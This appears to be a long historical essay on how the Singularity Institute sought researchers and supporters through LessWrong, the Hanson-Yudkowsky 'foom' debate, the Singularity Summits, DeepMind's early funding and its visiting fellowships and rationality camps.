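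The course could also give readers reasons to doubt the institute's argument about AI. Miller describes a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition can only make an event less likely. By the same reasoning, each step added to the argument about AI lowers the probability of its conclusion. If the argument needs five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is about 33% likely. But readers did not always apply such lessons to Yudkowsky's own claims, and Miller notes Yudkowsky's admission that training in rationality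 can do harm by giving people better tools for dismissing arguments they dislike.

### Hanson's case against a sudden takeover

Hanson, the blog's founder, was Yudkowsky's most persistent critic there. From 12 November 2008 the two argued over whether a general AI could improve itself so fast that one project would leave the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints 27 posts by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests, including Miller.

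Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another in a cycle. Its managers plan to run this cycle in private until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that they had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of brains, since farming was too low a standard, and that he would distrust it if it talked about discounted cash flows.

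Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and ran a skilled team on that principle for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without taking over anything. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate in a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better if UberTool's plan was unreasonable.

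Hanson then listed what decides how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when rivals can copy one another or share standards. Information about farming and industry had leaked, so their inventors gained much less of a lead than the first living things had, and he expected leaks to continue.

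Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list once Hanson had reworded a sentence. Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate, whereas Yudkowsky used the word for an AI's goals and conduct. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson seemed to know very little of his position, although they had shared a blog for two years by then. He then added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought that recursivity and the advantage accumulated from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse made Engelbart's engineers only slightly better at designing the next tool, but an AI that improved itself would be a better designer. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs should accumulate more advantage than human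 teams with tools.

The answer mattered a great deal to the Singularity Institute, because searching a large audience for a few geniuses makes sense if a few deep insights are enough to build the first powerful AI. If good design instead needs thousands of small insights from a large community, a few geniuses working in private will not build it first, and there is little point in searching for them. Neither man persuaded the other. Hanson titled one of his last posts in the exchange *What Core Argument?*, and they debated the question again in person in 2011.

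In the first survey of LessWrong's readers, reported in *Survey Results*, 114 of the 166 respondents had an opinion on whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's version of the Singularity was right, and 85 of them chose Yudkowsky's. The other quarter chose Hanson's, which is a respectable minority on a site that Yudkowsky had founded, and far from the near-unanimity that would suggest indoctrination. But nobody had surveyed the same people before the debate, so the results cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Not everyone saw both sides, either. One reader had worked through an unofficial e-book of all Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2010, and realised what it was only after noticing that it contained just half of the debate.

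### LessWrong's rules

Five days into the debate, Yudkowsky asked readers what should become of the blog in a post called *Whither OB*. One reader who replied normally dropped any blog with more than two or three posts a week but had made an exception for this one. The replies also included a wish for a community of people trying to improve themselves, no more elitist than necessary, that would do part of the job of the popular book Yudkowsky was planning. The plan that followed was to build a more open sister site from the source code of Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on submissions. Members could write posts as well as share links.

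According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009. He moved his old posts there so that newcomers would have something to read. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog.

To keep order, Overcoming Bias asked commenters to stay under 500 words and to write no more than two of the ten latest comments, while LessWrong relied on votes. Members voted posts and comments up or down, the votes each member received added up to a score called karma, and editors promoted selected posts to the front page. This was useful to an institute that wanted to see who reasoned well in public, because the members did the first round of sorting. It is harder to say whether they rewarded good reasoning. In the 2009 survey, people who had read more of Hanson and Yudkowsky had higher karma, but they may have learned either to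 argue better or to say what other members liked to hear.

Yudkowsky asked members not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence for LessWrong's first two months, to keep the new site on its subject. Members nicknamed these the "Topics that Must Not be Named", and LessWrong's entry *Topic that must not be named* records that some also spoke of "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The restriction was mild compared with his 2010 ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who failed to help create it. It also fit his proposal that each cause keep its claims to importance out of the common forum. But it expired at the end of April 2009, and older posts on AI stayed on the site throughout. Some members expected the institute to set up a separate blog for AI and the Singularity. By 2011 the institute listed catastrophic risks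 among the subjects LessWrong studied.

During the moratorium, Yudkowsky wrote posts about how people might practise rationality together, which make up the e-book's last sequence, *The Craft and the Community*. One contains his proposal that different causes should share teaching material. Another, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, argued that sceptical people do badly at joint projects because they voice their objections in public but keep their agreement to themselves. An organisation that depended on donations from sceptics had reason to care about this.

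Local groups followed. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) mentions chapters in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and over 20 other places. The institute intended to write materials to make the meetings "more fun and more productive". In that year's reader survey, 231 people said they had been to a meeting.

### Who the readers were

By August 2011 the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, by the institute's count. The institute could expect one of them to be a one-in-a-million person if such people were only ten times as common among visitors as in the public. Far fewer people stayed, since most visitors probably read a page and left. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor from soon after the founding, ran surveys in 2009 and 2011. The second had 1,090 respondents, and he could confirm posts on the site from only 519 of them.

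| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Men | 96% | 89% |
| Median chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe killing over 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Median guess for the year of the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 |

Both surveys covered only people who chose to answer. Libertarians were the largest political group in 2009, at 45% of those who gave a readable answer. In 2011 they were 32% of all respondents, slightly behind liberals. One member attributed the difference to the site's origin on a rather libertarian blog, which suggests that Hanson's audience shaped the early membership as much as Yudkowsky's lessons did.

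One reader found it worrying that most of the 2009 respondents seemed to be in computing or engineering. He wrote that engineers are used to systems that someone designed and may go badly wrong on problems that nobody designed, and he feared an echo chamber. In 2011, about a third of respondents, 366 people, were computer scientists, and 174 worked in the hard sciences. Only 43 worked in AI and 15 were mathematicians, while 65 had a doctorate. These were few trained people for an institute that needed new mathematics. The 470 students were better prospects because they had not yet chosen a career.

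In a 2011 survey, 194 LessWrong readers chose an engineered pandemic as the threat to humanity they feared most, and 180, or 16.5% of respondents, chose unfriendly AI. Five years of posts had not persuaded most readers that AI was the greatest threat. There is some evidence that the posts shaped belief on other subjects. In a 2009 survey, members who had been around longer and had read more were more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and to expect cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, to work. Yudkowsky had argued for both. There was no such link for belief in God or in aliens. But Alexander had tested a couple of hundred correlations and warned that some would arise by chance, and people who already agreed with Yudkowsky may have been the ones who kept reading.

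The 2011 survey also roughly tested how well readers judged their own knowledge. Respondents guessed the year Newton published his *Principia* (1687) and stated how confident they were. On average they were 34% confident, and 42% of them were right. Alexander compared them with members of the public who had answered fifty trivia questions in a separate experiment, and the readers did significantly better. The comparison is weak because one group answered a single question and the other answered fifty different ones. The readers also made the usual errors at the extremes of confidence. Of those who said they were 100% sure, 29% were wrong.

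Neither survey recorded whether anyone had changed careers, the most important question for recruitment. Only later surveys of people working on AI safety covered how they had entered the field.

### A Harry Potter story and the book that never came

LessWrong's most effective advertisement was a piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky began in 2010. In it, Harry has a scientist for an adoptive father and sets out to understand magic by experiment. In the 2011 survey, 196 respondents (18%) had found the site through the story, compared with 121 through friends and 96 through search engines. Overcoming Bias was the only larger single source, with 302. Other blogs together had sent 259, but none that respondents named had sent more than 18.

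The story recruited readers and took up Yudkowsky's time. According to the EA Forum's history, he turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, he left community-building because the institute had gained enough supporters for him to concentrate on AI research. Both accounts may be correct, but for different months.

The institute had meanwhile placed its hopes in books. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, interviewed the institute's staff and noted that Yudkowsky was writing two on rationality, which would turn the Sequences into something readable and marketable. Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000 was the institute's highest, in a budget of around $500,000. The Strategic Plan that August justified the expense by saying that the books would reach new audiences "that may contain the technical researchers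 we need". Even if donations did not grow, Yudkowsky, the institute's main theorist, was to finish the books and "return to Friendly AI research", its main work.

Neither book appeared. Instead, MIRI released the e-book in 2015, let buyers choose the price, and timed the release to coincide with the last chapters of the Harry Potter story. The e-book was roughly 600,000 words long, more than twice the upper limit Yudkowsky had given Baez for the popular book.

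Commenters on the announcement doubted that the book would reach new readers. One had considered buying copies for friends but decided against it. He wrote that the book had no hook, used technical terms without explaining them, and treated religion as the standard example of error, which would put off a young relative of his from a devout family. He thought it was "preaching to the choir". Bensinger accepted several of his points but thought that removing the hostility to religion would require writing an entirely new book. Another commenter said the Harry Potter story was already an accessible version, and a third had found that the people most willing to try the e-book were those he had already got interested in the story.

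In his preface to the collected Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that his largest mistake had been to teach the theory when practising it was the harder part. His second was to choose impressive, abstract examples, because he had wanted to help people solve big problems and had neglected their everyday lives. That choice makes more sense if he was looking for a few researchers than if he was trying to teach the public.

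By then LessWrong's best-known writers had left for their own blogs. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a steady fall in activity during 2015 and 2016 that led some people to declare the site dead. The reader survey does not reflect this decline. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists 3,083 responses for 2016, the most of any year, so the totals depend heavily on where people advertise the survey. In 2017 a new team under Oliver Habryka took over the site, and that year's survey drew about 300 responses.

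## The Singularity Summits, 2006–2012

In May 2006, six months before Overcoming Bias opened, the Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference where well-known speakers discussed the future. It was meant for people who would rather listen to talks than read hundreds of long blog posts. The summit took place every year until 2012, and Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture investor, helped pay for it.

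### From a free day at Stanford to a two-day show

The first summit, on 13 May 2006, was formally a Stanford University event. When the life-extension blog Fight Aging! called the institute its main driving force, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, wrote in to say that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised it and that the institute was one of three co-sponsors. His email, which appears in the blog's post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, adds that Thiel had become involved partly because the institute's aims, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed him. Emerson had an interest in this version, but Thiel did appear on stage at four of the seven summits.

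Admission to the 2006 summit at Stanford was free. Upcoming's online events listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), listed around 1,800 seats. A month before the event, Yudkowsky forwarded the press release to the Extropians' list and told readers to reply quickly because seats were going fast (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006).

The organisers gave sceptics a prominent place. Douglas Hofstadter, the author and cognitive scientist, spoke second and used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human intelligence to computers, according to an audience member's blog post, *short attention span theater* (2006). Another blogger, in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), found Hofstadter's talk as interesting as Kurzweil's and noted that Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described his prize-winning robot car and said little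 about the Singularity.

By 2007 the institute was presenting the summit itself, over two days and with 17 speakers. The publicity, quoted in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Modha, 2007), promised a debate about "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher, spoke at the 2008 summit.

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks for all seven years. The last column of this table gives the titles closest to the institute's warning about AI.

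| Year | City | Some of the speakers | Talks closest to the institute's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thrun, Bill McKibben, Eric Drexler | Bostrom, *Artificial Intelligence and existential risks*; Yudkowsky, *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion* |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro, Thiel | Yudkowsky, *The Challenge of Friendly AI* |
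| 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil, John Horgan, Justin Rattner | None, going by the titles |
| 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Marcus Hutter, Stephen Wolfram, Thiel | Salamon, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*; Yudkowsky, *Cognitive biases and giant risks* |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Terry Sejnowski, James Randi | David Hanson, *Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.* |
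| 2011 | New York | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, David Ferrucci, Tyler Cowen | Yudkowsky, *Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence* |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin, Norvig | Luke Muehlhauser, *The Singularity, Promise and Peril* |

MIRI does not give attendance for individual years. It says the summit regularly drew more than 800 people, and the Singularity Institute put the number at about 1,000 in its 2011 plan. Both are the organiser's own round figures. If the Stanford hall was at least two-thirds full in 2006, the free first summit drew more people than a typical later one.

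### Money, press and famous names

The summit took years to become profitable. In August 2011 the institute wrote that the summit was "beginning to yield a profit" and could keep growing without extra donations. The institute hoped to find corporate sponsors and to hold more events abroad if they covered their costs, for instance in Australia, where spin-off conferences had started in Melbourne the year before. It also wanted lines of credit, because paying staff and renting event spaces kept leaving it short of cash. It did not say how large the profit was, so it is impossible to tell how much of its budget of around $500,000 that year the summit could have covered.

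The Summits helped the institute get coverage in *TIME*, *Scientific American*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*, which rarely had a reason to write about a charity with a handful of staff. Famous speakers also helped to attract others, since someone who had never heard of the Singularity Institute might still accept an invitation to speak where Norvig and Hofstadter had spoken. This helps explain why the programme included Grandin on how different people think and Randi, a stage magician and debunker, on scientific consensus.

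Recruiting researchers mattered less in the institute's own account. In 2011 it said the summit spread its message, raised funds and "sometimes" brought top-level researchers to work on problems related to AI. It listed university visits, friendly professors, and mathematics and programming contests as ways to find researchers, much as the doctoral student had proposed two years earlier. It listed the summit separately, as a way to gather people and money in general. This made sense, because an audience of a thousand people who bought tickets to hear about the future would include few who could work on Löb's theorem. The organisers had almost no way to spot them in a lecture hall, while on LessWrong they could at least read what people wrote.

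### Salamon's talk and the company it kept

Anna Salamon's talk at the 2009 summit was the plainest statement of the institute's case on any of the programmes. She made four claims:

1. Intelligence is powerful enough to remake the world.
2. An intelligence explosion could happen very fast.
3. An explosion that nobody controls would kill us and wipe out nearly everything we value.
4. A controlled one could save us and nearly everything else we value. Achieving it is hard, but worth a try.

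Newcomers need the most persuading on claim 3, and a talk could do little more than sketch the reasoning that Yudkowsky had spread over many blog posts. Claim 4 also needs support beyond the other claims, because an attempt is only worth making if it has some chance of working.

Salamon's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion being likely. One blogger who gave it a very low probability still concluded from the recording that people should prepare for it, and compared this to wearing a seat belt on a short drive. The comparison is a little generous, because people understand how seat belts work and nobody in 2009 knew how to control an intelligence explosion. The same blogger praised Salamon for leaving out favorite transhumanist topics such as life extension, which can put off people who care just as much about the fate of humanity.

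The rest of the programme dealt largely with those concerns. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, compared the Singularity with a "Methuselarity". Stuart Hameroff spoke on a "conscious pilot" model of the brain, and Kurzweil gave two talks, one on how predictable the exponential growth of information technology is. Of the 30 talks and panels MIRI lists for 2009, only three have titles about danger or securing a good outcome: Salamon's, Yudkowsky's on giant risks, and Ben Goertzel's on beneficial general AI.

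Thiel, the summit's main backer, also disagreed with the institute about what to fear. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that he told the 2009 audience a robot uprising was not his biggest fear for the future. He worried more that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Near the end of the same summit, he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey, where they were asked when they had first wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to save the world. But Thiel wanted to hurry general AI along, while Yudkowsky wanted someone to solve the problem of its goals before anyone built it.

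The mixture helped the institute to be heard. Many in the hall presumably came for Kurzweil, and Salamon could make her case to people who would never have read LessWrong. But the mixture also made the warning look like one more futurist belief. Hodson, writing nine years after the 2010 summit, judged only from talk titles such as *AI against aging* that the people there "tended towards the messianic". Most people who heard of the event second-hand also had only the titles to go on. An AI researcher deciding whether to take Friendly AI seriously would have found it on the same program as a 2011 talk on Project "Immortality 2045".

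### Speakers who took up the subject

The 2011 plan lists Chalmers, Omohundro and Miller as summit speakers who later produced important work relevant to the institute's mission. It does not describe the work or address whether they would have done it anyway.

Omohundro, a computer scientist, spoke in 2007 on *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. The summit gave him an audience, but it can hardly have introduced him to the subject, since the institute was already working on it. Miller, the economist who later reviewed Yudkowsky's e-book, spoke in 2008 on how societies might react to the Singularity and contributed to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky that winter. He was evidently close to the group by then, and his talk may have been as much a result of his interest as a cause of it.

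Chalmers is the best example of what the summits could achieve. He was a leading philosopher of mind, known for his work on consciousness, and in 2009 he spoke on simulation and the Singularity. A conference invitation gives an established academic a reason and a deadline to work out his views on a subject he might otherwise ignore. He and Omohundro also spoke at the Melbourne conferences, so their interest lasted beyond one appearance. If the summits turned even one such person towards the subject, they did something that was difficult to do through blogs, because senior academics rarely had the time or inclination to read the Sequences. But none of the three joined the small research team that Yudkowsky was trying to assemble.

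### How DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel

The summit's most consequential meeting was unrelated to recruiting for the institute. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, gave a talk in San Francisco on how to build artificial general intelligence. He said some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, while others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he considered the wrong level to study. Hodson compares the second approach to examining a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. Hassabis proposed imitating the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed the name of his company, DeepMind, which nobody had yet mentioned in public.

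According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and the lecture was "an alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously, so this account of his motive is second-hand.

Hassabis talked to *The New York Times*. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel and describes a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis, once the world's second-best under-14 chess player, knew that Thiel loved the game and had prepared for the meeting for a year. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same number of points but have different strengths. This persuaded Thiel to see him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder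 Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Hassabis said in a 2017 talk that Thiel decided to invest the first time he heard the pitch.

Metz and his colleagues leave out the summit, and Hodson's account doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Both appear in *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. According to the summary, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. This is consistent with the programme, since Legg gave a talk that year and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky.

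Thiel and his venture fund invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in a round that Hodson puts at £2 million, so 70% of DeepMind's first money came through this introduction. Some accounts also credit Jaan Tallinn, an investor who spoke at the next two summits. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn corrected one of these accounts, saying that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

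DeepMind would probably have struggled to replace Thiel as an investor, because few people in 2010 wanted to invest in AI, and he had never invested outside the United States. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, reports that the company's contrarian stance helped make him comfortable, and few investors want that. But the founders did not strictly need the summit to reach him. Metz and his colleagues write that all three already had a connection to Yudkowsky, who had known Thiel for at least four years, and Legg could have asked for an introduction by email. The summit put everyone in the same city in the same week and gave Hassabis a respectable reason to be there. Yudkowsky's acquaintance with both sides deserves more of the credit, though the summits had helped to keep Thiel within reach.

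Thiel's fund held over a quarter of DeepMind's shares when Google bought the company in January 2014. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* values the stake at around $164 million, assuming the reported price of $600 million. That is more than 300 times the institute's annual budget at the time of the summits. The institute had been looking for Friendly AI researchers, but its best-documented introduction brought money to a team that set out to build general AI. Suleyman told *The New York Times* that DeepMind's founders aimed to reduce the dangers of AI without stopping its development. The company became one of the leading AI laboratories, and critics later accused Yudkowsky of speeding up the race he feared.

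### The sale to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012, two months after the last of the seven summits, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the event, the Singularity Institute's brand and the singularity.org web address, but gave no price. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of the university, which ran courses on fast-moving technologies for entrepreneurs and executives at a NASA site in California. The institute agreed to change its name and to help produce some of the later summits.

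Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, gave two reasons. The meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began using the word for the study of self-improving AI, and a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. The money would also help pay for technical research, and he said the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

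Some LessWrong readers suspected that the institute also wanted to drop an embarrassing name. Muehlhauser's first reason is similar, since the summits had done as much as anything to broaden the meaning of "singularity". The university planned to expand the conference around its own courses, where AI and robotics shared one of eight tracks and the others covered subjects such as energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. That would have diluted the institute's warning further, but the institute was no longer responsible for the programme.

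In 2012 the institute sold the conference that Kurzweil had headlined and kept LessWrong, in effect choosing Yudkowsky's vision over Kurzweil's. It gave up its largest live audience but may not have lost much by it. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* includes the argument that Kurzweil's vision fits the comparison between the Singularity and religion far better than Yudkowsky's does, yet never caught on in the same way. That view comes from someone close to Yudkowsky's circle.

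## Summer interns, visiting fellows and rationality camps, 2008–2012

The institute's staff also invited small groups to California to live and work together, which let them learn far more about each person than they could about people in a summit audience. They began with interns in the summer of 2008, though nobody seems to have described that first summer at length. One intern wrote a year later that ideas he had tried out there still influenced his writing. Another came back in 2009 and agreed with Anna Salamon, who organised the later programme, that it felt like learning to think.

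### Fifteen readers in Santa Clara

In the spring of 2009 the institute (SIAI) appealed on LessWrong for skilled volunteers and possible summer interns. The site was still observing its two-month silence on AI, but the organisers made an exception because summer was close. Applicants wrote to Salamon, who did the first screening. The only requirements were that they be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The organisers promised special consideration to promising young people, but mostly wanted older applicants who had already succeeded at something.

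The institute had no particular vacancy in mind and was "currently seeing who's out there". One reader asked why it was recruiting now, and said the last useful thing he had seen from it was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which was five years old. He was told that new projects would start if a group of interns came.

That summer 15 LessWrong readers shared a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and, by one intern's account, an excellent library. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, spent his five-week vacation there. He worked on the Singularity Summit's website and on *The Uncertain Future*, a site that calculates the implications of visitors' own probabilities for future events. He also worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, read a great deal and argued about decision theory. He had worried that he would not be talented enough to contribute. Afterwards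 he still did not claim to be as talented as most of the others, but he thought he had been useful because he could keep hacking away at a project.

### How a fellowship worked

In December 2009 the institute replaced the summer group with a visiting fellowship that people could join at any time of year. Applicants emailed Salamon to explain why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence, and could add project ideas. She used the email to decide whether to ask for more information. Fellows stayed from one week to three months. The institute paid for room and board, and for flights if needed, but offered no stipend.

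The terms suited students and people between jobs. One reader, who thought the usual stay was a month, wrote that he would find it hard to take that long off work without pay, though he did not blame the institute for its limited funds.

Sample projects for fellows included editing and publicising *The Uncertain Future*, improving LessWrong's wiki, helping to plan a popular book, and making videos about the dangers of AI. More ambitious fellows could write academic papers on questions such as how fast an intelligence explosion would go or what goals an AI would be likely to have. They could also research decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". That wording excluded work that might help somebody build a general AI, so fellows could learn about the institute's central problem without working on the design of a seed AI.

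Salamon also wanted fellows to think about their long-term careers. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills would make him useful in a few years, she told him, and anyone else serious about the subject, to write to her. In her experience, people chose better ways to reduce existential risk when they discussed the choice with others. The fellowship provided career advice as well as housing, and it could succeed even if a visitor never worked for the institute.

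The tone was grander by the following summer, when the Singularity Institute (2010) told readers that it was tackling "the world's most important task". One reader asked for a defence of the claim. Others announced that they had applied, and members gave them karma. One commenter approved of the karma because it encouraged the open agreement that Yudkowsky had found lacking online.

### What the fellows made of it

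The accounts fellows posted are warm. One 2009 fellow wrote that he had come away understanding the field of existential risk instead of guessing about it. Another, who had returned to the house as a volunteer to help write papers, found talking with people immersed in these ideas more motivating than following them online.

A visitor who spent two weeks at the house gave a more measured account, comparing the stay to a two-week LessWrong meetup. He had done some rationality exercises, changed some of his beliefs about AI, and written a post and a wiki entry among people who considered that a good use of time. He said he was now "in the network", which would make it easier to contribute later. He planned to become as successful as he could in the field he most enjoyed and give some of the proceeds to reducing existential risk, which made him a likely donor to the institute rather than one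 of its researchers.

A fellow who looked back after a longer interval was more sceptical. He too had felt at the end of his term that the experience would change his life, but most of the effects faded within some months, though some combination of factors did make him permanently happier. He concluded that self-help programmes rarely have lasting effects, however much people praise them when they finish. His account should probably count for more than the others, most of which date from within a year of the stay. It is still one person's memory, and people who disliked the house or lost interest in AI had little reason to return to LessWrong and say so.

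### Salamon's candidates and Yudkowsky's team

The two-week visitor also wrote that Yudkowsky had nothing to do with the fellowship and probably didn't know the visitor was there. Yudkowsky did know some of the fellows. Kaj Sotala, who was living at the house in 2010, described how Yudkowsky came by one Monday looking for people to keep him company while he worked on his book about rationality. He was writing very slowly without the constant feedback he had got from blogging. When Sotala sat with him that Wednesday, Yudkowsky beat his daily record for words written and asked Sotala to come back. This contact helped Yudkowsky write a popular book, but did little to test whether Sotala or anyone else could do his kind of research.

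Salamon sought a wider range of skills than the rare mathematical talent that Yudkowsky wanted for his team. Besides general ability, an aspiration to be rational and a passion for the cause, she listed 14 traits that would count in a candidate's favour, including management experience, extraversion, marketing skill, web design, a legal background and being unlike the typical LessWrong reader. Only one, "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", resembled what Yudkowsky wanted. It was first on the spring list but fourth in December, after management, social skills and an interest in other people. The summer 2010 appeal moved back towards Yudkowsky's preference by mentioning a tendency to win mathematics competitions. A reader who had taught such students objected that many of them attempted only problems they were confident of solving, which is a bad habit for research on a problem that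 nobody knows how to state.

Salamon's list made sense for a charity that had to run a conference and write papers. The fellowship could also have found a mathematician by chance, since someone who doubted his own ability might come for a week, solve a problem on a whiteboard and stay. The institute's openness to visitors was better suited to finding such a person than its forbidding recruitment page had been.

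But several things made this unlikely. Yudkowsky was planning at least a year of mathematical study for his own next stage, whereas fellows stayed for three months at most. The one person who claimed to know what the team required neither chose nor supervised the fellows. The exceptional people he had in mind could also earn a great deal elsewhere. According to Karnofsky, by February 2011 three of the residents had begun to receive $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) on top of room and board, while the others got nothing more. Someone who already wanted to work on Friendly AI was not well served either. One reader of the 2009 call said his main interest was creating Friendly AI, not rationality, and asked whether any online community was devoted to the research. He had learned a lot from reading LessWrong for a little over a month, but it was about rationality.

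By early 2011 the fellows' work had become more technical. They were trying to model friendliness and to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent settles on the best overall policy and then follows it whatever it observes. They were also thinking about why we see no signs of alien civilisations and what that implies for humanity's chances of spreading to the stars. Yet the staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the basic groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which might cost several million dollars a year once they had "the right team available". After three summers of residents, Yudkowsky was still looking for that team, and he planned to attend a conference on general AI at Google that year, hoping to make the connections he needed to build it later.

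### Where the participants went

The institute put biographies of its 2009 summer fellows online but does not seem to have published any follow-up on what they did later. Even less information is available about the 2008 interns. The cases below are therefore few, and they lean towards people who stayed close enough to the institute for some record of them to exist.

A few participants went to work for the organisation. Jasen Murray ran the fellowship by 2011 and was one of the three residents who received a monthly payment. The others were Peter de Blanc, a research fellow who had submitted a paper to the Google conference, and Steve Rayhawk, who had been surveying the literature on general AI. Shulman, the Swedish developer's co-author in 2009, was working with Salamon to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Sotala later published academic work on the risks of AI. These were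 real gains for an organisation with four full-time employees, and some of the work was research, but none of these people filled the missing half of Yudkowsky's programming team.

Others took the ideas back to ordinary careers, as the two-week visitor intended to. The staff also told Karnofsky that "a friend of the community" had joined a Google team working on general AI and that another might follow. They offered this as a sign that outsiders respected the group. However, the friend may never have been a fellow, and the hire added talent to the kind of project that the institute feared.

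Murray and his colleagues put the cost of the fellowship at about $15,000 a month. Over a full year that would come to $180,000, more than a third of the institute's budget. They added that the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations, which, if true, would mean that the institute got the fellows' labour nearly free. That estimate is generous, since some of the donors were presumably on good terms with the institute before they visited and would have given something anyway. Murray was also describing a programme that he ran himself.

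He closed that version of the fellowship at the end of March 2011 and turned to a much more intensive scheme.

### Ten weeks of boot camp

The Singularity Institute announced its new scheme in *Rationality Boot Camp*, where the organisers said they wanted to build the kind of programme that universities would run if they wanted to teach people to think. From early June to mid-August, participants would rise, meditate, cook, attend classes and exercise together six days a week. They would learn to bet at the right odds, and they would learn drawing to help them notice details they usually missed. They would also practise rejection therapy, making requests they expected others to refuse, to get used to hearing no. The institute covered room, board and airfare. Some of the group would finish at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. The organisers also promised to run A/B tests, giving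 different groups different exercises and comparing the results, to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training".

One reader calculated that the camp would total 660 hours if it ran 11 hours a day, like army basic training. He doubted that mental exercises could fill the time as physical drill does, and suggested first running two separate one- or two-week camps and comparing them. Another reader asked whether participants could refuse an exercise, since she never felt bound to do something she had not specifically agreed to. A third replied that an immersive course could have "unfortunately cultic effects" and that people needed detailed information before consenting.

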